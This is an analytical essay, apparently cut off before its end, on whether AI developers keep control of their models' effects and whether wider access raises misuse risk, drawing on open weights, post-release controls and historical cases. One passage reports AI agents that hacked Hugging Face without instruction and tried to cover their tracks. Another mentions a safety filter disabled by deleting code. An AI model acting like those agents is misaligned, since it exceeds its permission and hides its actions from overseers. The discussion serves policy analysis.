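# Do the makers of powerful AI lose control of its effects, and does wider access make harm more likely?

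## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Companies that train powerful AI models decide at the outset who may use them. A company can keep a model for its own staff, sell access to it over the internet, or publish it for anyone to copy. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much a company can still control what people do with its model, and whether harm becomes more likely as more people gain access to it.

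Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI, gave a pessimistic answer in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. In an extract published as *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (2023), he wrote that makers "quickly lose control over the path their inventions take" once they are released, because other people copy and adapt them, each change has further consequences, and nobody, however well-meaning, can guarantee what users will do. He cites inventors from Gutenberg to Nobel whose work had effects they did not intend. He adds that potential harms grow as tools become more powerful and as access to them widens.

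The book argues that AI is special because of its generality, speed and price. Mitcham and Fuchs, who review the book in *AI's Wave*, summarise the worry about price, which is that a local laboratory or a laptop might now cause disruption that once took an army or an industrial base. They find the book compelling when it argues that containment looks impossible, but they think many of its remedies are naive. They also expect historians of technology to find its picture of successive "waves" simplistic.

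### Three claims, and what would count against them

Suleyman's passage does not distinguish between its claims about makers, misuse and accidents. Evidence for one claim often does not support another.

The claim about makers is that a developer, meaning the company or group that trains a model and first decides who may use it, soon loses control of the model's effects. If this means only that a developer can't prevent every harm, it is true of almost anything; Suleyman compares developers to Henry Ford, who could not stop a car accident. A stronger reading, that a developer's choices make no difference, is one Suleyman rejects in the same passage, writing that decisions "at the source can still shape outcomes". Evidence can test a claim between these two, about how much harm a developer can still prevent after release and for how long. A record of developers spotting abuse and cutting it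 off, with the abusers then failing to find a substitute, would count against the claim. The substitute matters because a developer may fully control its own model while a rival's equivalent is free to download. How long a developer's control can prevent harm therefore depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a privately held model reaching some level of ability and a freely downloadable one matching it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can shorten that lag.

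The claim about misuse is that wider access brings more deliberate harm. A little arithmetic shows where it could fail. Let *N* be the number of people with access, *m* the share of them who would attempt some serious harm, and *d* the damage from each success. Let *s₀* be the chance that an attempt succeeds with the tools people already had, and *s₁* the chance once the model is available. The harm that access adds is then roughly

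*N* × *m* × (*s₁* − *s₀*) × *d*.

The difference in brackets corresponds to uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with their earlier tools. The whole product is a crude version of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible.

Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people have access and one in a million, or a thousand in all, is a would-be attacker. If one attempt in 200 succeeds with ordinary tools and one in 100 with the model, successes rise from five to ten. (Ten thousand vetted users, at the same rate, would most likely include no attacker.) But *s₁* also depends on the defenders, who get the model too. If they use it to repair weak systems until only one attempt in 400 succeeds, successes fall to two or three, and wide access has reduced the harm. So the claim fails if trials find no uplift,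 or if the offence-defence balance (whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more for what each spends) favours defence strongly enough.

The claim about accidents concerns people who mean no harm. Unintended harm grows in step with use only if each user's chance of causing it stays about the same, and there are reasons to expect that chance to fall. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues point out in *Democratising AI* (2023) that wide release shows developers uses they could never have tested or even imagined, which lets them improve the model. If accident rates fell faster than use grew, that would count against the claim. Aviation is an encouraging precedent. In an interview reported in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman gave safe aircraft as an example of successful containment and credited "an extremely strict licensing regime". But licensing limits who may build and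 fly aircraft, while almost anyone may buy a ticket, so the example doesn't show which kind of access matters.

Models have become more capable and more widely available over the same years, so a rise in harm alone cannot show whether capability or access caused it. Better evidence comes from comparing people who have a model with people who don't, or comparing the effects of one model under different terms of release.

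### Weights and the range of access

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model, so the most important fact about any release is who gets the weights. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights and others can use it only through the developer's service or a licensed host. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights.

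Most real arrangements fall somewhere along a range of access. Seger and colleagues describe this range as running from models that only a select group knows exist, through several kinds of partial access, to full open-source release.

| Kind of access | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Everything, including ending the project |
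| Restricted access through a service | The developer or a licensed host | Choose the users, watch use, cut it off |
| General hosted service | The developer or a licensed host | Watch use and cut it off, with far more users to watch |
| Restricted download | Approved applicants | Choose the recipients and hold them to a contract |
| Open weights | Anyone | Publish fixes that users may ignore |
| Leaked copy | Anyone who finds it | Little beyond legal threats and requests to take copies down |

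Restricted access here means releasing a model, or its riskiest abilities, only to approved users. Access can widen without the developer's consent. In 2023, Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA language model to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues recount that the weights were circulating publicly within a week. Even when the weights or code stay secure, others can rebuild a system from the published idea. Seger and colleagues also describe how Google researchers published a method for imitating a visual style with an image generator but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Eleven days later, one person had rebuilt the method on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and then released it.

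### What a developer can do after release

Post-release control means whatever a developer can still do once others are using its model. For a hosted model, the controls listed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) include monitoring use, limiting its rate, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model.

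All of these work because every request travels to a computer that the developer or its host runs, usually with an account attached. The developer can log requests and look for patterns, cap how many an account may send, close the account, or replace the model overnight for everyone. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) separates restrictions on usage from restrictions on users. A usage restriction might be a filter that checks the prompt for forbidden subjects, or a second program that checks the answer. A user restriction might be an identity check against a list of known scammers. Usage filters could be clumsy. When the paper was written, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

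Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. Requests to the copy don't reach the developer, so it can't log them, limit them or close the user's account. The copy keeps working even if the developer withdraws the hosted version. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but the people it would most like to reach have no reason to install it. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it for another purpose, merge it with other models, remove its safeguards, compress it to run on cheaper machines, connect it to software tools and pass on the result. Anderljung and Hazell note that deleting a few lines of code switched off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

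Toh and Jain conclude that nobody should publish the weights of the most capable models, while weaker ones should stay widely available. Their list shows that a developer that hosts its model has more options, but not that developers use those options well, and a careful abuser may send requests that each look innocent. They acknowledge that researchers have also removed protections from a closed model, through the provider's own customisation service, but argue that with a closed model the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access.

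### Misuse, accidents and combined harm

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", excluding accidents and incompetent use. The definition depends on the user's intention, which outsiders often have to guess, and on what counts as harm, which they concede makes misuse a political concept. For example, they count a government's use of face recognition to track a minority as misuse, though the government may call it public safety.

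Unintended harm comes in two forms that call for different remedies. In the first, a single user causes an accident, as when a programmer trusts an AI assistant too much and ships insecure code. Seger and colleagues mention the concern that such assistants make insecure code more likely. In the second, harm appears only when many uses combine. Suleyman's examples of overused antibiotics and of refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer fit this form, because a single prescription or fridge did almost no harm.

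A developer that hosts its model can block a fraudster's account, and it can warn a careless programmer or improve the code the model writes. But when harm comes from the combined effect of many people's reasonable use, there may be no account worth blocking, and the developer would find nothing wrong in any individual request. It would have to measure effects across all its users and then change the product for all of them.

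### What "democratising AI" means

Advocates of wide access often speak of democratising AI. Seger and colleagues found that people use the phrase for four separate aims:

- **Use:** making it easier for many people to use AI systems, as when Stability AI promised that Stable Diffusion would let billions of people make art.
- **Development:** letting more people design, adapt and examine models, which usually requires some access to the models themselves.
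- **Profits:** spreading the money that AI earns. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind a firm to donate a meaningful part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output.
- **Governance:** spreading influence over decisions about AI, for instance through legislation, public hearings or assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

These aims can conflict. If the public prefers to restrict some kind of model, democratic governance means less democratic use. Benefits can also spread without wide access. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers gain much from using an AI system for drug discovery, and others could use it to find toxins, but everyone can benefit from the medicines. Emad Mostaque, as chief executive of Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. Seger and colleagues observe that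 he was defending the publication of models and did not address who should make such an important decision as whether to publish them.

They conclude that the value of wider access depends on the interests and values of the people it affects, and that access is not good in itself. Where "democratising" only means making something available to everyone, they prefer the term "broad accessibility". Their view leaves the final decision to democratic governance, which is easier to accept in principle than to arrange. As they acknowledge, existing democratic institutions can settle only matters that stay within the borders of democratic societies, and downloaded models cross borders freely.

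### Control of effects and control of the system

In AI safety, "loss of control" often has a second sense, in which an AI system acts against the people who operate it. A developer can lose control of a model's effects without this happening. For example, a fraudster running a downloaded model that obeys every instruction fully controls the system, but its developer has no control over the effects. An attack in July 2026 was closer to this second sense. About 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, the agents at times sought to cover their tracks. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reported that nobody had asked them to attack. Escapes have some limited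 relevance to the argument about access, because a developer that cannot control its own system cannot control that system's effects, and each new holder of the weights is one more operator who has to keep a system in check.

Suleyman has used "containment" in both senses, though the balance between them has changed. In 2023 he defined it as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage, which included stopping them from spreading. In another extract from the book, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he described technical, social and legal guardrails and warned against imagining a magic box. He offered nine questions for judging how containable a technology is, such as whether its price is falling and whether it favours attack or defence. Only one concerned autonomy. *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame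 AI*, a summary of his interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), gives the same order of priorities. In it, the near-term danger was the spread of powerful capabilities to small groups, and misaligned autonomous AI was perhaps a decade away.

Suleyman's emphasis began to shift in November 2025, when he asked in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) how anyone could "contain (secure and control)" a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He treated bad actors and "crazy garage tinkerers" as a further complication. By January 2026 he defined containment in the narrower sense, as setting boundaries on an AI system, restricting its agency and enforcing the limits, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026). He wrote that alignment, the effort to make a system act on human values, had to rest on containment, and that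 without enforceable limits it was little more than "asking nicely".

Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, calls the models themselves "contained". According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the draft requires a model to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, use no more access than its task needs, and stop when its authorisation expires. The draft also addresses misuse by forbidding help with weapons and offensive cyberoperations and providing for monitoring. The code is still a statement of intent, because Microsoft has not trained its current models on it and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

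Suleyman has made similar statements elsewhere. In an interview carried in Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026), he said the shared aim of AI companies is "to try to control a superintelligence". Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) reports that Suleyman called for laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. On 30 November he went further, saying "if we can’t align it we should not build it" (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026).

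The remedies have changed along with the word's meaning. In 2023 he favoured licences and export controls, which restrict who gets a technology. A rule that a model must accept shutdown constrains the model instead, and it offers no protection when the user means harm and doesn't want to shut the model down.

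## Theories of unintended consequences and the historical record

Suleyman's worry that makers lose control of what they make is much older than AI. Over the last century, a sociologist, a philosopher of technology, a historian and a mathematician each proposed a different explanation for why plans and inventions have unintended consequences.

### Merton's five reasons

The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote the classic account, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He was thinking of laws and customs as much as machines, and he gave five reasons why deliberate acts have results that nobody planned.

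Merton's first reason is ignorance. People often have to act before they know enough, because the knowledge doesn't exist yet or would take more time and effort to acquire than they can spare. The second is error, especially assuming that what worked last time will work again. The third is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow. The fourth is basic values, since people may do what their principles require without weighing the consequences. His example is the Protestant ethic, whose followers worked hard and saved, grew rich, and in time lost the austerity that had made them rich. The last is the self-defeating prediction. Marx forecast that workers would grow steadily more miserable, but Merton argued that socialist preaching helped workers to organise, which slowed that trend.

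Ignorance may excuse a maker, but the immediacy of interest hardly does. A company that rushes out a product it already suspects is risky, because a rival is close behind, would gain little from more research and could have chosen otherwise. Suleyman's remark about makers losing control covers both cases, but the outcome is beyond the maker's control only in the case of ignorance.

Merton also warned that unforeseen results are not necessarily bad, and that it is hard to establish afterwards what people intended, because they adjust their accounts to fit the outcome.

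### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

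Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing many of them too.

Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions they could correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if someone can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and is easy to undo. By that test, hosting an AI model is more corrigible than publishing its weights, because the developer can't recall published weights.

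Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some ability to predict harm. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring smog. He argues that a developer who knew nothing about the effects of each option might as well choose at random. But developers usually know something about the effects, as with the electric car in 1990, which was new but whose effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Croy's more modest advice is to make sure that some of the options under development are easy to correct.

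Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect the rest of his advice, such as keeping options open, building systems that tolerate error and making experts less dogmatic. Collingridge also preferred many small units to dependence on a few very large ones. For AI, that preference conflicts with the test of corrigibility, because keeping a model's weights private makes a mistake easier to correct but can also leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers.

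The evidence for Collingridge's dilemma from the past forty-odd years is mixed. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Edward Parson reviews how industrial countries handled environmental and safety risks over that period. He finds the tension between knowledge and control everywhere, but he rejects the extreme conclusion that control is impossible. One reason is that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose effects chemists understand. Regulators typically act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, but they do catch up, which is enough as long as the damage is reversible.

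Civil nuclear power is the most awkward case for Collingridge, because he thought it showed his dilemma at its strongest, yet Parson counts it as a success. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 released so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and projections add some 4,000 later cancer deaths. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers never learned to calculate the risk of a meltdown precisely, but they were able to compensate with several layers of protection because the danger was concentrated in a few plants with competent operators and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. Parson adds that a few decades may be too short a time to judge rare disasters, and that the diversion of nuclear material into weapons remains a serious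 unsolved risk.

### Tenner's revenge effects and Wiener's fast machines

Suleyman borrows the term "revenge effects" from Edward Tenner, the historian who wrote *Why Things Bite Back* (1996). A revenge effect works against the original purpose, whereas a side effect, such as hair loss from a leukaemia drug, is unrelated to that purpose. Spraying a pesticide has a revenge effect when the few resistant insects survive and breed, leaving farmers with pests that the pesticide can't kill.

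Tenner sorted such effects into types. A review by the Center for Applied Policy Research cites air conditioning as an example of a "rearranging" effect, because it cools the building and heats the street. A "repeating" effect occurs when people use a labour-saving device to do more of the same work. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, gives the example of household appliances, which raised standards of cleanliness and left people doing as much housework as before. Tenner also noticed that success against a sudden danger often leaves a slow one behind. According to a review in the London Review of Books, faster evacuation of Americans with serious head injuries in the late 1970s saved many lives but left far more people needing daily care for brain damage.

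According to Invention & Technology's *Why Things Bite Back*, Tenner rejected both the idea that technology is an irresistible force and the idea that good managers can predict and control it. The London Review identifies the weakness of his theory, which is that it has categories but no common mechanism. Insects evolve resistance because survivors breed, but no similar process explains why a telephone network fails. Whether something counts as a revenge effect also depends on which purpose the observer attributes to the inventor.

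A list of revenge effects also doesn't show how large the harms are relative to the benefits. Times Higher Education's *Silent revenge of the gypsy moth* (1996), a review of Tenner's book, reports that airbags had by then saved 1,500 lives in the United States and killed 22 infants. The deaths were a true revenge effect, but airbags were still plainly worth having. The review adds that such numbers are seldom available. Where economists have measured an effect of this kind, it often offsets only part of the benefit. Drivers of more efficient cars do drive more, but Parson reports that this cancels at most about a third of the fuel saved.

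In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described a draughts program at IBM that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He was concerned with speed because he thought people might not fully understand what such a machine did until long after it had done it.

Wiener's most useful point is that an off switch only helps if someone knows in time that they should use it. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient has healthy muscles but can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory whose owner had programmed it for maximum output. The owner could have stopped it on any day, but went bankrupt after learning six months too late that nobody was buying the bottles.

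Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will and only works out the consequences of what people put into it. That may be right, but it doesn't help the owner of the bottle factory, whose machine did exactly what he told it to do. Developers of hosted models are in a similar position when harm builds up slowly across many users.

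### Four makers and what they foresaw

Suleyman supports his claim with examples of famous inventors. He writes that Thomas Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people wanted it for music.

In *The Phonograph and its Future* (1878), Edison named dictation as the machine's main use and proposed recorded books for the blind, but he also wrote that it would "undoubtedly be liberally devoted to music". He pictured a friend recording a song in the morning to entertain guests that evening. He listed capturing sounds without the speaker's knowledge or consent among the things the phonograph could already do. He thought it practically impossible to say so early where its uses would end. Collingridge described this difficulty a century later as half of his dilemma.

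Edison foresaw music but misjudged how much it would matter. Gitelman, in *How Users Define New Media*, describes how a company leased phonographs to offices from 1888, without much success, because office workers resisted a complicated and temperamental device. Recording History's *The Cultural Impact of Recorded Music* relates that in late 1889 the manager of the Pacific Phonograph Company put a coin-operated machine in a saloon, where it could play one song. According to Time, Edison's backers urged him to sell the phonograph as entertainment, but he resisted while competitors signed up musicians, and agreed only later. By 1909 the industry was producing about 27 million records a year. Edison had already announced in *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888) that his predictions of ten years earlier "are now verified", which resembles the after-the-fact rationalization in Merton's example of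 the fallen rider.

Edison had a company and a famous name, but he still couldn't make people want a dictation machine. He never controlled demand, so he can't have lost control of it. Listeners found a better use for the phonograph than he had, and nobody suffered, which is a reason to be careful about inferring harm from a maker's loss of control.

Suleyman is wrong to write that Alfred Nobel intended his explosives "only" for mining and railway construction. The claim is roughly true of dynamite, which Nobel patented in 1867 and which was used mainly in mines and tunnels, though he could not stop Irish republicans from bombing British cities with it in the 1880s. But in 1887 he patented ballistite, a smokeless propellant for guns, and he sold it to the Italian government. In 1894 he bought Bofors, a Swedish arms maker. The peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner recalled him telling her that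 his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, because nations would recoil from war once two armies could annihilate each other in a second.

Nobel therefore foresaw the military use of his explosives and earned money from it, but was badly mistaken about where it would lead. He did lose control in a narrower sense. He shared technical details with a British government committee, and two of its members then patented a similar propellant, cordite. Nobel's company sued and lost. The copying that Suleyman describes did happen, but Nobel had designed the copied invention as a weapon.

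It is hard to be confident about Johannes Gutenberg, since most surviving records of him are legal and financial. He certainly wanted to make money, and he printed indulgences and Bibles for the Catholic Church, an early customer. In 1455, around the time he finished the Bible, his financier Johann Fust sued him and took over much of his equipment. Gutenberg had no patent, and his workmen could take the craft to other towns. By 1500, printers were working in more than 200 towns.

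Gutenberg never controlled what people printed, and he had been dead for almost fifty years when Luther published his theses. The press does seem to have helped Luther. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. But treating the Reformation as an effect that Gutenberg failed to control ignores the decisions of many authors, printers and princes.

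Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fit the theory of ignorance best. Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors introduced them as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike the gases they replaced, which had killed people when refrigerators leaked. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Parson finds that nearly all the most difficult environmental disputes of the period arose from discoveries like this one, of a kind of harm nobody had known about.

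The manufacturers never lost control of CFCs in the ordinary sense, since they owned the factories and could have closed them at any time. They had no reason to do so until 1974, and then they resisted for over a decade.

### Restrictions that worked

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a "seemingly immutable law" by which almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper, easier to use and eventually widespread. They treat nuclear weapons as a partial exception.

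At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four at the time, and there are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

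Kennedy's forecast, which he qualified with "unless we are successful", may be a good example of Merton's self-defeating prediction. Fear of proliferation helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and a system of international inspections. The United States also offered allies protection and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes.

Secrecy contributed much less. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published information, and they produced a credible design. But a design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country needs large, expensive plants to make either.

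Whether the makers of the atomic bomb lost control of it also depends on who counts as the maker. Suleyman's comparison with Henry Ford is true of the scientists but misleading about the American government. Some of the scientists who built the bomb urged the government in 1945 to demonstrate it before using it on a city, but the government went ahead without a demonstration. The scientists had no control over the weapon once they delivered it. The government lost its monopoly on the bomb but kept control of its own weapons.

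Governments also brought CFCs under control once they wanted to. The 1987 Montreal Protocol set a timetable for cutting production, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. Countries have eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment.

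The treaty had several advantages. A fairly small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Anyone with the right instruments can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Replacing CFCs also had an unintended effect of the kind Tenner describes, because many of the replacement gases strongly warm the climate. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

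The biologists who first combined DNA from different species acted before anything had gone wrong. They paused certain experiments in 1974, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, or bacteria weakened so that they couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

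Parson explains that research of this kind is unusually easy to control, because public agencies pay for much of it and the scientists know one another. He is less sure what Asilomar proves. No disaster followed, but that could be because the biologists managed a real risk well or because they gambled and were lucky. The rules also bound only people willing to follow them, and during the same years the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that used the new genetic techniques. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that well-meaning researchers can limit accidents, but poor evidence about misuse.

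### A restriction that failed, perhaps fortunately

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their messages. Companies could generally export only weak versions with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days using idle workstations. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but allow the authorities to recover the keys.

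The US government's efforts to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s failed. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon reached the internet and other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters also printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. A researcher found a serious flaw in the government's Clipper encryption system in 1994, and few people bought devices that used it. By 2000 the government had removed most of the export limits.

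In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that the advantages of widespread cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. Most security specialists would agree today, since online shopping, banking and private messages all rely on it. But ransomware gangs use the same mathematics to lock their victims' files, and police sometimes can't read messages that they have a warrant to read. Restricting cryptography also did harm. In the 1990s the government tried to deny strong encryption to foreigners by allowing only weak keys in exported software. In 2015, fifteen years after it gave up the rule, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted these "export" keys and that an attacker could trick a browser into using them, which left ordinary users less secure.

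As a rough measure, Zimmermann lost control of PGP within days, and almost nobody now wishes he had kept it.

### Which cases people remember

A writer can reach nearly any conclusion about technology by choosing the right examples. Suleyman lists inventions that spread across the world, which is why readers recognise them. Inventions that stayed rare come to mind less easily. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no one has produced a confirmed human clone in the thirty years since. A 1995 treaty prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people, and no army has used them regularly.

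The glossary of *The Coming Wave* makes the problem worse by defining a wave as the global spread of a generation of technology. A technology that governments contained at the start would never count as a wave, and presumably few people would call it foundational. Waves therefore spread almost by definition, and the pattern can't be used to estimate how likely the next technology is to spread.

Bias can also run the other way. Parson deals mainly with environmental and safety risks in rich democracies with capable regulators. The cases in which biologists and physicists feared the worst all ended well, but we could not have observed them otherwise, because nobody would have survived. A fairer test would list technologies when they are invented and follow all of them, including those that fail for commercial reasons. The cases here are too few to estimate a rate, but they refute the idea of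 an immutable law and give some hints about what makes containment easier.

In their review, Mitcham and Fuchs object to Suleyman's call for an "Apollo program" on AI safety by citing the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between "the moon and the ghetto". Landing on the moon was a hard engineering problem with a clear end point, whereas ending poverty has no agreed solution or end point, and they think AI safety is more like ending poverty. They also note how often Suleyman writes about what "we" must do. He admits that no such "we" exists and proposes to build one. Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development worldwide, and they suspect Suleyman of the wishful thinking he criticises in others.

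The Montreal Protocol partly answers them, since it did produce something like a global "we". But its task was much more like reaching the moon than solving the problems of the ghetto. Governments had a short list of chemicals to eliminate, a way to measure them and replacements for them, whereas no instrument can detect unsafe AI.

### What made control possible, and how AI compares

Control lasted longest where people needed something scarce for each new copy of the technology and outsiders could see them making it.

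| Technology | What stays scarce | Whether outsiders can see it | Cost of another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Often, because the plants are large | High, since each bomb needs its own material |
| CFCs | Chemical plants, owned by few companies | Yes, from air samples | Moderate |
| Early recombinant DNA research | Trained scientists and public grants | Partly, through funders and journals | Low for a trained laboratory |
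| Strong cryptography | Nothing, after publication | Hardly at all | Almost nothing |
| Training a leading AI model | Advanced chips and skilled staff | Partly, because data centres are large | Does not apply until the weights leave |
| Published model weights | Hardware to run them | Hardly at all | The cost of a download |

AI has two rows in the table because it looks a little like nuclear technology before a developer publishes a model's weights and like PGP afterwards. The nuclear comparison holds because only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, and training requires specialised chips that few companies can make and data centres that are hard to hide.

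The most important difference between powerful AI and nuclear weapons is that a trained model can be easily copied. A country that steals a bomb design still has to make its own plutonium. Training a model takes a vast amount of computing, but anyone who downloads the weights can use the model without repeating the training. Running a large model for many users, or running thousands of agents at once, still takes a lot of hardware, though a single user with modest aims needs much less.

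Demand matters as well as supply. Governments could persuade other countries to do without nuclear weapons by offering them protection, and could persuade manufacturers to give up CFCs by letting them sell substitutes. People who wanted strong encryption had no substitute for it, and companies and governments that want highly capable AI may not have one either.

Parson's review suggests that another difficulty is the range of things people call "AI". He lists AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology among technologies whose boundaries are so vague that rules tend to catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. When legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research, scientists avoided the clumsier bans by making small changes to their methods. A law about CFCs could name the molecules, but a law about dangerous AI has to rely on a measure such as the computing used in training or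 test results, both of which can change from year to year.

Cryptography is the closest precedent for published weights, and wide access to it turned out well largely because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. But people can use a model that finds flaws in programs either to repair those flaws or to exploit them.

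## Arguments about whether wider access makes the world safer

There are too few historical cases to predict what will happen as powerful AI models reach more people, so philosophers and security scholars have tried to reason from general principles. In the summer of 2026, their arguments became part of a public quarrel among technology companies.

### Why one release is enough

Suppose several developers have each trained a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Each wants to do what is best for the world and must judge whether publishing the weights would do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a group will publish too often even if nobody in it is selfish or biased. Once one developer publishes, everyone has the weights, so the most optimistic developer effectively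 decides for the whole group.

The size of the effect follows from elementary probability. Suppose publishing would in fact do harm, and each developer has an independent chance *p* of wrongly concluding that it wouldn't. One developer holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

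If *p* is 5%, a harmful release has a 23% chance of happening with five developers and a 64% chance with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a model in which each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus random error. The more harmful the action, the larger the error an agent must make to think it a good idea. If the harm is only as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), then with four agents it is about as likely as not that at least one will make the mistake. They give a real example from 1859, when many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia and only one, the landowner Thomas Austin, needed to think that a dozen or two would do little harm.

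The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently. But AI developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. If they always made the same mistake at the same time, the chance would be 5% with twenty developers, just as it is with one. Commercial motives, however, raise *p*, because a company that profits from publishing has a reason to believe that publishing is safe.

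The curse also applies only when the release would do harm. If it would do good, the same arithmetic makes it nearly certain that somebody will release the model, which is the right result. The curse is therefore a reason for developers to distrust their own optimism, but not evidence that any particular model is dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should pool their evidence, hold a vote, or demand a stronger case for acting than they would if the decision were theirs alone. They concede that this advice might have done badly in the past, when mavericks were responsible for much progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against it. Phil Zimmermann's release of PGP is a similar case. A reply on an internet forum, *The Unilateralist’s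 “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that mavericks were especially useful when most scholars deferred too much to authority. They think scientists defer much less now.

### Easy nuclear weapons

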